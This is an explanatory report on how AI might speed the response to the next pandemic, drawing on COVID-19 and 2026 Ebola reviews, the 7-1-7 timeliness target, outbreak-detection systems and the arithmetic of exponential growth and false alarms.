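# Which AI Capabilities Would Most Strengthen the Response to the Next Pandemic

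## What has to happen in a pandemic response, and where could AI help?

A pandemic is an epidemic of an infectious disease that spreads across a large region, often several continents, and infects a substantial part of the population. COVID-19, which began in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, is the best-documented case. Governments have reported about 7.1 million deaths from it, and estimates of the true toll range from about 18 million to 35 million.

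Outbreaks are far more common than pandemics. The World Health Organization (WHO) has counted more than 1,200 outbreaks of epidemic-prone diseases in 188 countries since 2011 (WHO, *Health emergencies*). Since September 2025, the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks, have included a category called "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely between countries, or is likely to, that threatens to overwhelm their health systems and disrupt their societies, and that calls for coordinated international action. The 2026 Ebola epidemic ranks one level lower, as a "public health emergency of international concern", which WHO declared on 17 May (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), although the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone had 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December (WHO,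 *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

Governments, research funders and AI developers have to decide which uses of AI would most reduce illness and death in the next pandemic while giving the least help to someone who wants to cause one. The answer depends on which steps a response involves and where delays occur.

### From the first signal to a vaccine

A response starts with a signal, an unverified report or data pattern that may indicate an outbreak. For example, a doctor may notice three patients with the same unusual pneumonia, or a laboratory's weekly count may jump. Signals also come from event-based surveillance, which means searching news, social media and informal reports for signs of an outbreak rather than counting reported cases. Most signals turn out not to be outbreaks.

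Verification means finding out whether a signal is a real outbreak and, if so, of what disease. Somebody has to travel to the place, examine patients, take samples and get them to a laboratory for testing. The Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify WHO once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency, and 24 hours to give a first reply when WHO asks about a rumor. Neither period starts until the government makes that assessment or WHO asks. Congolese authorities declared the 2026 Ebola epidemic on 15 May, for instance, but genetic sequencing put its start in February, according to Global News' *2,000 people in Congo dead amid rapidly expanding Ebola outbreak* (2026).

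Identifying the pathogen is often the hard part of verification. Most laboratory tests look for one named pathogen or a short list of them, so a negative result rules out those pathogens but leaves the cause unknown. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can find a pathogen without knowing what to look for. Once the pathogen's genome is known, laboratories can build a specific test and vaccine developers can start work.

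Hospitals have to treat the first patients before they know what disease they are treating. If the outbreak grows until patients outnumber beds or staff, hospitals also have to triage, deciding whom to treat first and where. The shortage may be partly due to a lack of information. *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2025), a review of ten gaps in the COVID-19 response, reports that during Italy's first wave some regions ran badly short of intensive-care beds while others had beds to spare, and the country had no central system for moving patients between them.

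Doctors also need to know which treatments work, and finding out requires clinical trials. A platform trial is a standing trial that tests several treatments against a shared control group and can add or drop treatments as results come in. These trials need to enroll sick people, so one that opens after a wave has passed may never produce an answer.

Supply means getting masks, oxygen, tests and drugs to the places that are about to need them. In March 2020, nearly half of the US health facilities in one survey were out of or running low on N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter airborne particles. Trump and colleagues cite that survey as a sign that the supply chains were fragile and opaque.

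Vaccines and new drugs usually come last. Along with antibodies and diagnostic tests, they are medical countermeasures, the products that responders use against an outbreak. Developers have to design a candidate, test it in animals and then in people, get regulatory approval, manufacture it in quantity and deliver it.

Many of these steps overlap. Care and supply begin on the first day, and a vaccine candidate may exist before the first trial of an existing drug has results. Isolation, contact tracing and distancing run alongside all of them, and for a new disease they are usually the only way to slow the spread in the early weeks. But some steps do wait for others, and the one whose delay holds up every step after it is the bottleneck. Speeding up any other step gains little. If software detects a signal three days sooner but the samples still leave on the same weekly flight to the capital,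 the response is no faster.

### Why days matter

If the number of infections doubles every five days, 100 infections become 1,600 after 20 days. A response that starts 20 days late therefore faces sixteen times as many infections and sixteen times as many contacts to trace. In general, a delay of t days multiplies infections by 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time in days. At a five-day doubling time, each day of delay adds about 15 percent. These figures hold only while growth is exponential, before many people are immune or have changed their behavior, so the sixteenfold increase describes the size of the outbreak when the response begins, not the final toll.

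*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before strong restrictions, with a range across countries of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Earlier estimates were mostly five to seven days. If cases double every three days, a 20-day delay multiplies them about a hundredfold.

They also measured how long a country has to wait to see whether its measures work. Daily cases in both the United Kingdom and Italy kept growing at the same exponential rate for about nine days after the first nationwide measure, increasing roughly eightfold. The daily count reflected infections more than a week old because of the incubation period and the time from first symptoms to hospital admission and a test result.

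Two quantities set the doubling time. One is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The other is the generation interval, T, the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. If every interval is the same length, then R = e^(rT), where r is the daily growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r; both formulas appear in a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. Putting them together gives

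D = T × ln 2 / ln R.

With a generation interval of five days and R at 2, cases double every five days, as in the example above. If R is 3, the doubling time is a little over three days. If R is 1.5, it is about eight and a half days, and cases grow by a factor of five during a 20-day delay instead of sixteen. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks.

R alone is therefore a poor guide to how much time there is. Pellis and colleagues point to an early estimate of 2.2 that was based on a doubling time of 7.4 days. With a shorter generation interval, R would also be 2.2 for an epidemic that doubles in under three and a half days.

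Crowding, frequent contact and low immunity in the population shorten the doubling time. Isolating the sick, tracing their contacts, distancing and vaccination lengthen it. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) estimates that R fell from 1.55 to below 1 after control measures began in that outbreak, which was caused by the same Ebola-family virus as the 2026 epidemic.

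How hard it is to reduce transmission depends on when people are infectious. Pellis and colleagues compare two diseases. The first has an R of 4, but people infect others only after symptoms appear, so self-isolation by the sick can in principle achieve the 75 percent cut in transmission needed for control. The second has an R of 2 and needs only a 50 percent cut, but because most transmission happens before symptoms, achieving it may take mass quarantine of people who feel well. Against the second disease, a tool that identifies patients as they arrive at a clinic comes too late to prevent most of the infections they cause.

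The measured doubling time can also be misleading. It isn't affected if testing misses the same share of cases every day, but if the share that testing catches is falling, the epidemic seems to grow more slowly than it really does. That share can be very small. Trump and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States was detecting between one in ten and one in twenty COVID-19 cases in March 2020.

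### The kinds of AI in question

"AI" covers several quite different tools, and they bear on different steps.

A classifier takes one item, such as a chest X-ray, a set of vital signs or a news report, and outputs a label, such as "pneumonia" or "high risk", or a probability. An anomaly detector takes a stream of data, such as daily clinic visits or pharmacy sales, and flags departures from the usual pattern.

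Forecasting models use the recent course of an epidemic, often with data on travel, weather or policy, to predict cases or hospital admissions over the coming days or weeks. Some use the classic equations of epidemiology, while newer ones learn patterns from data. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (2026), Lau, Metcalf and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not yet changed epidemic modeling as they have other sciences, and that most epidemic models still work for only one pathogen.

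Language models take in text, and now often images and sound, and produce text such as summaries, translations, answers or computer code. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as databases or a web browser, to carry out a task with many steps. Language models can also be used for forecasting. PandemicLLM, a system from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, uses one to forecast hospitalization trends one to three weeks ahead from case counts, genetic surveillance, policy and population data, according to the review *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*.

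Biological design models learn from large collections of protein or genetic sequences. Given a sequence or a description of a desired property, they can predict how a molecule will fold or behave, or generate a new candidate molecule for a laboratory to make and test.

The main candidates for each step look like this:

| Step | Kind of AI | What it might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Anomaly detectors, language models | Flags in clinic data; news and rumors sifted in many languages |
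| Verification | Language models | Scattered clinic and laboratory records gathered for the investigator |
| Identification | Classifiers | Genetic fragments in a sample sorted into known and unknown |
| Care | Classifiers | An estimate of each patient's risk of getting worse |
| Trials | Language models and agents | Eligible patients found in hospital records; less paperwork |
| Supply | Forecasting models | Expected admissions by district, and so the beds and oxygen needed |
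| Vaccines and drugs | Biological design models | Candidate molecules for laboratories to test |

Researchers do not expect equal gains in every row. Protein language models, a type of biological model, show great promise for working out how a virus's mutations affect its spread and severity, according to a University of Oxford summary of a 2025 review in *Nature* (republished by Lab Manager as *New Study Shows AI's Role in Pandemic Preparedness*). The same summary reports that large general-purpose models may bring only modest improvements over existing methods for estimating how fast a pathogen is spreading.

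### Help for whom, and how sure

That promising use is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. A better understanding of how mutations change a virus helps the people who update vaccines, but it might also interest someone who wants to cause harm. Searching local news for reports of unexplained deaths is of almost no use to such a person.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. In this field, it usually means how much more harm someone could do with biology. Researchers can estimate it by giving one group an AI system and another group only ordinary resources, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. A capability is defense-favoring if it helps those who protect the public clearly more than those who would attack it. That judgment can change depending on who has access, because a design tool open to anyone presents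 different risks from the same tool used only inside a few vaccine laboratories.

The benefits need weighing as carefully as the risks, because the literature on AI and pandemics mixes working tools with ideas. This report uses four evidence grades to distinguish the tools from the ideas.

The highest grade of evidence is measured benefit in real use. A health ministry would have this if it installed an alert system in half its districts and then showed that those districts confirmed outbreaks several days sooner than the rest. WHO already uses AI to detect health threats, but use alone does not show how much it helps. That requires comparing the results with what staff would have caught anyway.

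The prospective trial comes next, in which researchers fix their method in advance and test the tool on new cases as they arrive. For example, a study could randomly assign some emergency departments to use an AI triage tool and count deaths in departments with and without it.

A test on past data is weaker evidence. PandemicLLM's developers tested it this way, and its forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations were consistently better than those of the models in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's forecasting hub. But archived data are cleaner than the late and partial counts that officials see during an emergency, and developers who already know how the epidemic went can tune a model to fit it, even unintentionally. An accurate forecast also saves lives only if a hospital or ministry acts on it.

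The lowest grade is for ideas that have only been proposed. Lau and colleagues ask whether a single model, trained in advance on many diseases, could adapt to a new one from very little data. If it worked, it would be most valuable in the first weeks of an outbreak, when data are scarcest, but a proposal is not evidence that it would work.

### What one capability costs another

Health budgets are shrinking, so even a useful AI tool can be the wrong thing to buy. An article in Think Global Health describes a closed meeting during the 2025 World Health Assembly where doctors, epidemiologists, economists and AI engineers discussed how to build modern epidemic defenses on a limited budget. They advised governments to stop patching broken systems and deploy new technology, above all AI.

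The same article, though, asks governments for common data standards, because AI models need consistent terminology to function. The United States has more than 2,000 state, local and tribal health departments, which Trump and colleagues describe as using different data standards and reporting mechanisms. In poorer countries, models trained mainly on data from rich countries may also forecast badly where records are sparse. Part of the cost of an AI system is therefore repairing the existing reporting system, and in some places a courier contract or a stock of laboratory reagents would save more days for less money.

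Different parts of the response need the same scarce data and staff. The same hospital technicians could connect patient records to a triage tool or to a clinical trial, but in the first month of an emergency they may manage only one. Suppose an anomaly detector raises 100 flags a day and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours, the full working day of about six people. A district with eight trained investigators would have about two left to trace contacts.

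## What do reviews of past outbreaks say went wrong?

A health ministry needs to know which steps of its last response were slow before it chooses an AI tool. Most of the evidence comes from responders who reconstruct an outbreak together soon afterwards. The rest comes from inquiries, often held years later, in which outsiders question witnesses and read the files.

### How a review works

An after-action review is a structured look back at an outbreak response that records what worked, what failed and what to change. An early action review is the same exercise done during the outbreak, with a focus on the first days. The affected country leads both, according to WHO's *Emergency Response Reviews*.

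In Thailand, the after-action review takes place once the outbreak investigation closes. Rapid response teams attend, along with officials and staff of nongovernmental organizations who worked on the response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) describes how regional health officers search surveillance entries, investigation reports and laboratory results for the key dates, type them into a database by hand, and code the causes of delay at each step.

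Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*. The officials drew up a timeline for each event from old situation reports and earlier reviews, and asked the responders to fill in the gaps. They then met for a one-day workshop to agree on the findings.

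Both studies used the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response actions. Reviewers compute three intervals:

- detection: t_d − t_0, at most 7 days
- notification: t_n − t_d, at most 1 day
- response: t_r − t_n, at most 7 days

Here t_0 is the day the outbreak emerged, t_d the day anyone first recorded it in any system, and t_n the day a responsible health authority first heard of it. t_r is the day the last of seven early actions was completed: starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting proper care and infection control in health facilities, starting protective measures in the community, starting to inform the public, and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

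Four of the seven response actions count as complete as soon as they begin, so a country can meet the response target while its contact tracing or isolation wards are still much too small.

The least reliable number is t_0. For a disease that does not normally occur in a place, t_0 is the day the first patient fell ill, which investigators have to work out afterwards. If they later find an earlier patient, a detection that seemed to meet the target may turn out to have missed it.

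### West African Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 caused more than 28,600 cases and over 11,300 deaths (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026, *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa*). Watakulsin and colleagues report that doctors misdiagnosed the disease for months, and that a coordinated response did not start immediately even after they identified it.

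WHO asked the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, to examine its part in the Ebola response. WHO had not declared an international emergency until August 2014, although experienced staff had sent warnings in May and June. In its July 2015 report, the panel found the delay unjustifiable and concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the organizational culture to run a full emergency response.

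In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed COVID-19 for WHO's member states, came to a similar view of governments. It called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen after the alarm sounded at the end of January. The panel also wanted countries to measure preparedness by testing how their systems perform under real stress. The usual scorecards, Bochner and colleagues explain, counted what a country had on paper.

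The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has published seven reports since July 2024. NEN's *COVID verdict* (2025) reports that Hallett concluded the four UK governments often did "too little, too late", and that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on hospitals, *We coped, but only just* (2026), is mostly about physical shortages. It concluded that healthcare came close to collapse, having entered the pandemic with few beds, high occupancy and many vacant posts. Protective equipment ran short. Callers overwhelmed the 111 advice line, and waits for ambulances grew even for the most life-threatening calls. The report also found an error in the early infection-control guidance, which was based on the assumption that the virus spread by contact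 and did not consider how far it also spread through the air.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), on 19 November. Scientists in the UK had a reliable test in January 2020, but the country had no coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and community testing stopped in March. That left officials with little data on how fast the virus was spreading, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* (2026). A better forecasting model would have had almost no data to use, because the country lacked the laboratory capacity to produce it.

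Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* describes vaccine development as "an extraordinary feat". EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Care Home Failures as Families Describe Anger* (2026) says planners had treated the care sector as an afterthought.

Sweden is a useful check on the British findings because it never imposed a general lockdown. The 2022 final report of its Corona Commission supported the choice to rely mainly on voluntary advice. But it too concluded that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and that ministers had relied too heavily on a single agency's assessments.

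### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

On 5 May, WHO received an alert about a cluster of deadly illness in Ituri, a northeastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), with health workers among the dead. Laboratory confirmation came ten days later. By then officials knew of 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. That was about five times as many cases as West Africa had when its epidemic became public in 2014, according to a comparison of Ebola outbreaks by Think Global Health (2026). Nobody had acted on a run of health workers' deaths in April. The most widely available tests in the country do not reliably detect the Bundibugyo virus, and samples had to travel from Ituri to the capital, Kinshasa.

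The confirmed counts in the DRC since then are:

| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 321 | 48 | |
| 29 June | 1,333 | 399 | 36 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 77 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

The June figures come from Think Global Health and del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues, and the later ones from WHO. The epidemic grew very fast in June, and since August it has added cases at a roughly steady rate. If testing catches a constant share of infections, R is now about 1, far lower than in June but not low enough to end the epidemic.

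The true size of the outbreak is uncertain. One modeling group estimated total infections at three to ten times the confirmed count in early summer. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) reports that, on 1 December, 25 of the 40 newly confirmed deaths had happened in the community rather than in a treatment center. Patients who die at home have usually been near their families while infectious.

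By 2 December the virus had reached 69 health zones in eight provinces, 44 of which still had active transmission. Teams were following up 79 to 84 percent of contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent. WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, a lack of money and transport, poor mobile coverage, and communities' fear and displacement. Better data analysis would address few of these causes.

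### Uganda's early action review

Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day as the DRC and had 20 cases by 8 July, with no sustained spread. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the early action review that Uganda's health ministry held on 8 and 9 July.

Of the 74 participants, 38 came from the ministry, 24 from organizations carrying out the work and 12 from development partners. They split into nine groups, one for each part of the response, such as surveillance, laboratories, patient care and logistics. With a trained facilitator and a note-taker, each group rebuilt the timeline for its part, listed what had slowed the work and what had helped, and proposed remedies. On the second day the groups challenged one another's findings in a joint session.

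The agreed timeline begins on 8 May, when the earliest confirmed case crossed the border from the DRC. On 11 May a 59-year-old Congolese man sought care at a private hospital in Kampala, and on 14 May he died. That day a community leader alerted the head of Uganda's health services, which counts as both detection and notification. Laboratory confirmation and a public declaration followed on 15 May, and the last of the seven early actions was completed on 16 May. Detection took 6 days, notification less than 1 day and response 2 days, so Uganda met all three targets.

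Fifteen of the 20 patients had caught the virus in the DRC and five in Uganda. Three died. Health workers traced 831 contacts.

Participants attributed the speed to capacity that existed before the outbreak. The ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirmation. Kampala's main referral hospital had an 84-bed Ebola unit and trained staff. Laboratories had reagents, a courier network moved samples, and stores held protective equipment ready to ship. Uganda had built most of this over nearly two decades of Ebola outbreaks.

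They also found four weaknesses that cut across the groups or lay at the border.

Health workers were slow to recognize, isolate and refer Ebola cases, especially in private clinics. Most patients had fever and stomach symptoms, and few had the bleeding that staff had learned to associate with the disease. The alarm that started the response came from a community leader, three days after the patient had gone to a hospital.

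**Fragmented data systems.** Kayiwa and colleagues name ten digital systems among the things that helped, including systems for alerts, laboratory results and contacts. But participants complained that the reporting systems did not connect with one another. Some laboratory staff had no user accounts, and servers sometimes went down.

**Poor stock visibility.** Districts and regions could not track supplies in real time, and government and partners brought in goods through parallel channels.

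**Data sharing across the border was weak.** Uganda had signed agreements on joint surveillance with the DRC, and Kayiwa and colleagues list putting them into operation among the longer-term actions. Informal advance word of suspected cases in Ituri did help.

Reviews also found smaller problems. One border post did no routine screening after 6 p.m., and most private clinics had nowhere to isolate a patient.

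Uganda's score of 6, 1 and 2 was good, but health ministries in the region take Ebola very seriously and tend to handle it faster than measles or cholera. Bochner and colleagues assessed 41 events in five countries between 2018 and 2022. Officials met the detection target in 54 percent of them, the notification target in 71 percent and the response target in 49 percent. They met all three in only 27 percent. Kayiwa and colleagues compare Uganda's result with these overall figures, but a closer comparison is with the sample's 11 viral hemorrhagic fever events, the group that includes Ebola. Six of those 11 met all three targets. In Thailand, half of 1,435 events met all three targets.

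The six-day figure also depends on when counting starts. For a disease like this, Bochner and colleagues count from when the first patient falls ill, but Uganda counted from when a case crossed the border. The figure therefore measures how quickly Uganda noticed an imported case and excludes the weeks when the virus was spreading unrecognized on the other side of the border.

### Why Uganda and the DRC are not a clean comparison

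Uganda and the DRC faced the same virus in the same month. Uganda, where responders were ready, had 20 cases, and the DRC, where they were not, had 12,550. The comparison can't show how much readiness mattered, because too many other things differed. Uganda had warning and faced only a few imported cases, while the DRC faced an outbreak of unknown age in a mining region with armed conflict, displaced people and a laboratory on the other side of the country.

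The DRC's timeline is also uncertain. The first known suspected patient, a nurse, fell ill on 24 April, 11 days before the 5 May alert. Some models put the start of the outbreak in February, nine to thirteen weeks before the alert.

Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues compare the 2026 outbreak with a 2012 outbreak of the same virus in the DRC, which ended after 59 cases. They call the pair the closest thing to a controlled experiment that epidemic history offers. They point to the fall in US foreign aid to the DRC between the two outbreaks, which was about 40 percent in fiscal year 2025 and steepest in the last quarter, July to September. They concede that the timing does not prove the cuts caused the delay, and the US State Department disputes that they did. The comparison cannot settle the question, because the outbreaks also differed in place, mobility and conflict.

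Mukesh Kapila, a columnist who has worked in the region, reports in *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026) that public data are not enough to divide the blame among conflict, weak health services and international agencies. The nearest estimate he found was for cholera, with conflict accounting for about 12 percent of outbreaks in the DRC.

### How far to trust the reviews

Reviewers assess early warning signs already knowing the outcome. The deaths of four health workers within four days look like an obvious warning once everyone knows the cause was Ebola, but an officer in Ituri saw them against a background of malaria, typhoid and yellow fever. Reviews also start from real outbreaks, so they never count the similar clusters that staff rightly dismissed. Anyone judging whether an AI alert would have helped needs that count, because it determines how many false alarms the tool would raise.

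Hindsight also affects verdicts on timing. To say that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives, an inquiry has to model an epidemic that did not happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* record that in February 2026 the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about how its report on decision-making had presented modeling.

Participants may also be judging their own superiors. Uganda's groups named strong senior leadership among the things they praised most often, and just over half of the participants worked for the ministry. The leaders stayed away from the discussions, but Kayiwa and colleagues accept that participants may still have said what was expected of them, and suggest anonymous feedback next time. WHO recommends holding the review in the first or second week, but Uganda held it in the eighth because the ministry had not wanted to take staff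 off the response while cases were rising.

Outside inquiries avoid this problem but are slower, and their findings also depend on whom they hear from. Clinically Vulnerable Families, a British patient group, argues in *Covid Inquiry Modules 6 and 7* (2026) that the reports on care homes and testing overlooked people at high risk from infection.

The lack of numbers is a bigger problem for setting priorities. Reviewers call any condition that slowed an action a bottleneck, even if no later step had to wait for it, and they seldom say how many days each one added. Uganda's participants wrote that the late escalation of the first signal "slightly delayed" the investigation, but didn't say by how much. No review here estimates how many deaths a given delay caused. Bochner and colleagues list the link between speed and deaths as a question still to be studied, so even the 7-1-7 target rests more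 on the arithmetic of exponential growth than on measured outcomes.

Many of the recommendations are also old. Kayiwa and colleagues note that earlier, unpublished Ugandan reviews had already raised patchy monitoring of deaths and limited cross-border data sharing. By March 2026, the UK's governments had not responded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on decision-making, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. Since November 2025, the Cabinet Office has published a dashboard that tracks which recommendations the government has carried out. When reviews keep repeating a finding, the obstacle is probably money or authority, because the problem is already known.

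### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these reviews fall into four kinds. Sometimes nobody in the response had the necessary information. Sometimes the information existed, but nobody put it together in time. Sometimes people knew what to do but lacked the laboratories, beds, staff or money to do it. Sometimes responders had the information and the means, but the people in charge did not make a decision.

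Bochner and colleagues published counts for 129 bottlenecks, which makes a rough tally possible. Sorting them involves judgment. For example, network failures count here as missing capacity. Five bottlenecks concerning public trust and communication fit none of the four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples from the reviews | Bottlenecks, of 129 | What AI could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Clinicians do not suspect the disease; a neighbor's data do not arrive | 33 | Prompt clinicians; search informal reports |
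| Slow analysis | Late data entry; no early risk assessment | 6 | Combine records; summarize; forecast |
| Missing physical capacity | Laboratories, transport, protective equipment, emergency funds | 66 | Direct scarce supplies; help design tests, vaccines and drugs |
| Decisions not taken | Competing priorities; agencies that do not coordinate | 19 | Give decision-makers clearer forecasts |

Half of the bottlenecks are physical. About one in twenty is slow analysis, the failure that software treats most directly. The tally probably understates how much slow analysis would matter in a pandemic, because most of the 41 events were small, and a few people can keep track of the facts in a small outbreak. Even with only 20 cases, groups in Uganda had this problem in surveillance, logistics and reporting, and a pandemic produces many more records to reconcile.

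AI would help least where leaders had warnings but did not act. In February 2020, governments had the reports from Wuhan, and the WHO had already declared an international emergency. A forecast might have made the danger harder to dismiss, but governments were already not acting on the information they had.

AI could help with some gaps in physical capacity but not others. Bochner and colleagues cite Nigeria, which cut its median response time from six days to two with a standing fund for outbreak investigations and no algorithm. Forecasts can help send beds and oxygen to the right district, but they can't make up a national shortage. Vaccines and drugs are different because the ones needed may not exist yet. Bundibugyo virus, for example, has no licensed vaccine. In the 2018–2020 epidemic in the eastern DRC, caused by a different Ebola virus, vaccinators reached more than 300,000 people,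 which del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues consider the most effective measure taken. The 7-1-7 reviews cover only the first days and exclude the development of countermeasures, so the tally does not measure the value of faster vaccine design.

Missing information is the largest group of failures that AI might help with early. Low suspicion among health workers was the most common obstacle to detection in the five countries, with 12 of 41 mentions, and strong suspicion was the most common factor that helped. The most common obstacle to notification was that whoever detected the event did not tell the right authority. A tool that reads clinic notes could in principle catch both failures if someone has written the symptoms down.

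## Can AI detect an outbreak sooner?

Software already finds published reports of illness quickly and in dozens of languages, but it is much less certain that this helps health authorities confirm outbreaks sooner. In March and April 2026, public reports described four clusters of Ebola-like illness in central and eastern Africa. Officials knew about all four, but by June nobody had publicly explained any of them.

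Anomaly detectors that work on official case reports raise a signal when the count passes a threshold based on past counts, as *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* explains. This suits diseases that laboratories already count. A new disease has no past counts, and its first patients may be recorded as having malaria or ordinary pneumonia. Event-based surveillance can pick up such outbreaks earlier, because a journalist or nurse may report unusual deaths before anyone has a diagnosis.

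### From a news story to a question for a government

WHO's system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), starts by scanning news, social media and, in some countries, local radio. Health officials use it in 44 of the 47 countries of WHO's African region, according to an interview with Etien Luc Koua, who manages surveillance for WHO's African office, in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). Its findings depend on what people publish, and a district with no newspaper and poor mobile coverage produces very little text, whatever is happening in its clinics.

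Next, the software filters out irrelevant items. Older programs match keywords, so a search for "fever" also returns articles about football fever. A language model uses the whole passage, so it can distinguish a report of dead poultry from a chicken recipe. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues used one in a system that finds animal diseases in the news, where they had to filter out recipes and market prices. The model classified more than 85,000 articles from 28 European countries and extracted the facts from the relevant ones. The researchers want to close the usual gap of about two weeks between the start of an animal outbreak and its appearance in official systems.

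One outbreak can generate hundreds of stories with different spellings and case counts, so the software has to group duplicates by comparing the place, date, symptoms and number of people affected. Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025) describes the same problem in clinical records, where two reports may concern one patient under different names. Merging two separate outbreaks hides the spread of a disease, while failing to group copies of a story makes one rumor look like several independent reports.

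The remaining signals are ranked by how severe and unusual the illness is and how reliable the source seems. An analyst reads the top of the list, looks for other accounts of each item, and decides which to keep. This step takes expertise. *Analysing outbreak signals, 2013–2024* explains that outbreak feeds can overwhelm readers with duplicates and purely local events, and describes how senior infectious-disease doctors in Amsterdam each week pick out the items that matter to clinicians.

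Finally, somebody, such as WHO, has to ask the government concerned whether the report is true, and verification begins.

BEACON, which Boston University and HealthMap launched in April 2025, uses language models for most of these steps. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good (2026)* describes BEACON's workflow. BEACON's main model was trained on 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in 31 languages, covering 16 priority pathogens. Separate AI agents extract the key facts, assess the source's credibility, rate severity and urgency, and draft a report. Human editors check and expand each draft before publishing it for anyone to read.

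EIOS has a much larger user base, but according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) Strategy 2024–2026*, rapid expansion strained the system and made its technical development slow and fragmented.

### What the systems caught in December 2019

The best-known early examples of AI outbreak detection are HealthMap, which began in 2006 and is based at Boston Children's Hospital, and BlueDot, a Canadian company. HealthMap found one of the first signals of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Mexican news reports, according to *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*. BlueDot combined more than 100 sources in 65 languages with airline data.

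On 30 December 2019, an internal notice from Wuhan's health commission about pneumonia of unknown cause leaked onto Chinese social media. HealthMap sent an automatic alert before the end of the day, Boston time, but rated its severity only 3 out of 5. Within an hour, human editors at ProMED, an email service for outbreak news, published a fuller account. BlueDot alerted its clients on 31 December. The same day, EIOS picked up the ProMED report, and WHO's office in China found a public statement on the Wuhan commission's website.

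WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. WHO published its first outbreak notice on 5 January and declared an international emergency on 30 January.

BlueDot's lead depends on what one compares it with. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* puts it at nine days before WHO's official alerts, while the review that describes HealthMap's 2009 signal gives a week. The nine days appear to end on 9 January, when WHO issued a public statement about a new coronavirus. But WHO staff knew of the cluster on 31 December, so BlueDot was ahead of them by a day at most.

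All of these systems also relied on text that people in Wuhan had already written. The first known patients had fallen ill earlier in December, but outside programs had little to analyze until the notice leaked. An AI tool inside the hospitals might have led to detection two weeks or more sooner, provided that someone was willing to act on its output.

### Why most alarms are false

Real outbreaks are rare among the signals that these systems collect, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system takes in 10,000 signals, of which 10 are real outbreaks. It raises an alarm for 90 percent of the real outbreaks (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 99 percent of the other signals (its specificity).

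The system catches 9 of the 10 outbreaks. It also raises an alarm for 1 percent of the other 9,990 signals, which is about 100. Of its 109 alarms, only 9 are real, or about one in twelve. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)),

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of signals that are real outbreaks. Here p is only 0.001, and changing one number at a time shows what matters:

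| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 of the 10,000 signals are real | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Detecting a larger share of real outbreaks hardly reduces the investigators' work. Cutting false alarms from one item in a hundred to one in a thousand helps them far more. The last row shows why the same software can be useful in a district where outbreaks are common and a nuisance where they are rare.

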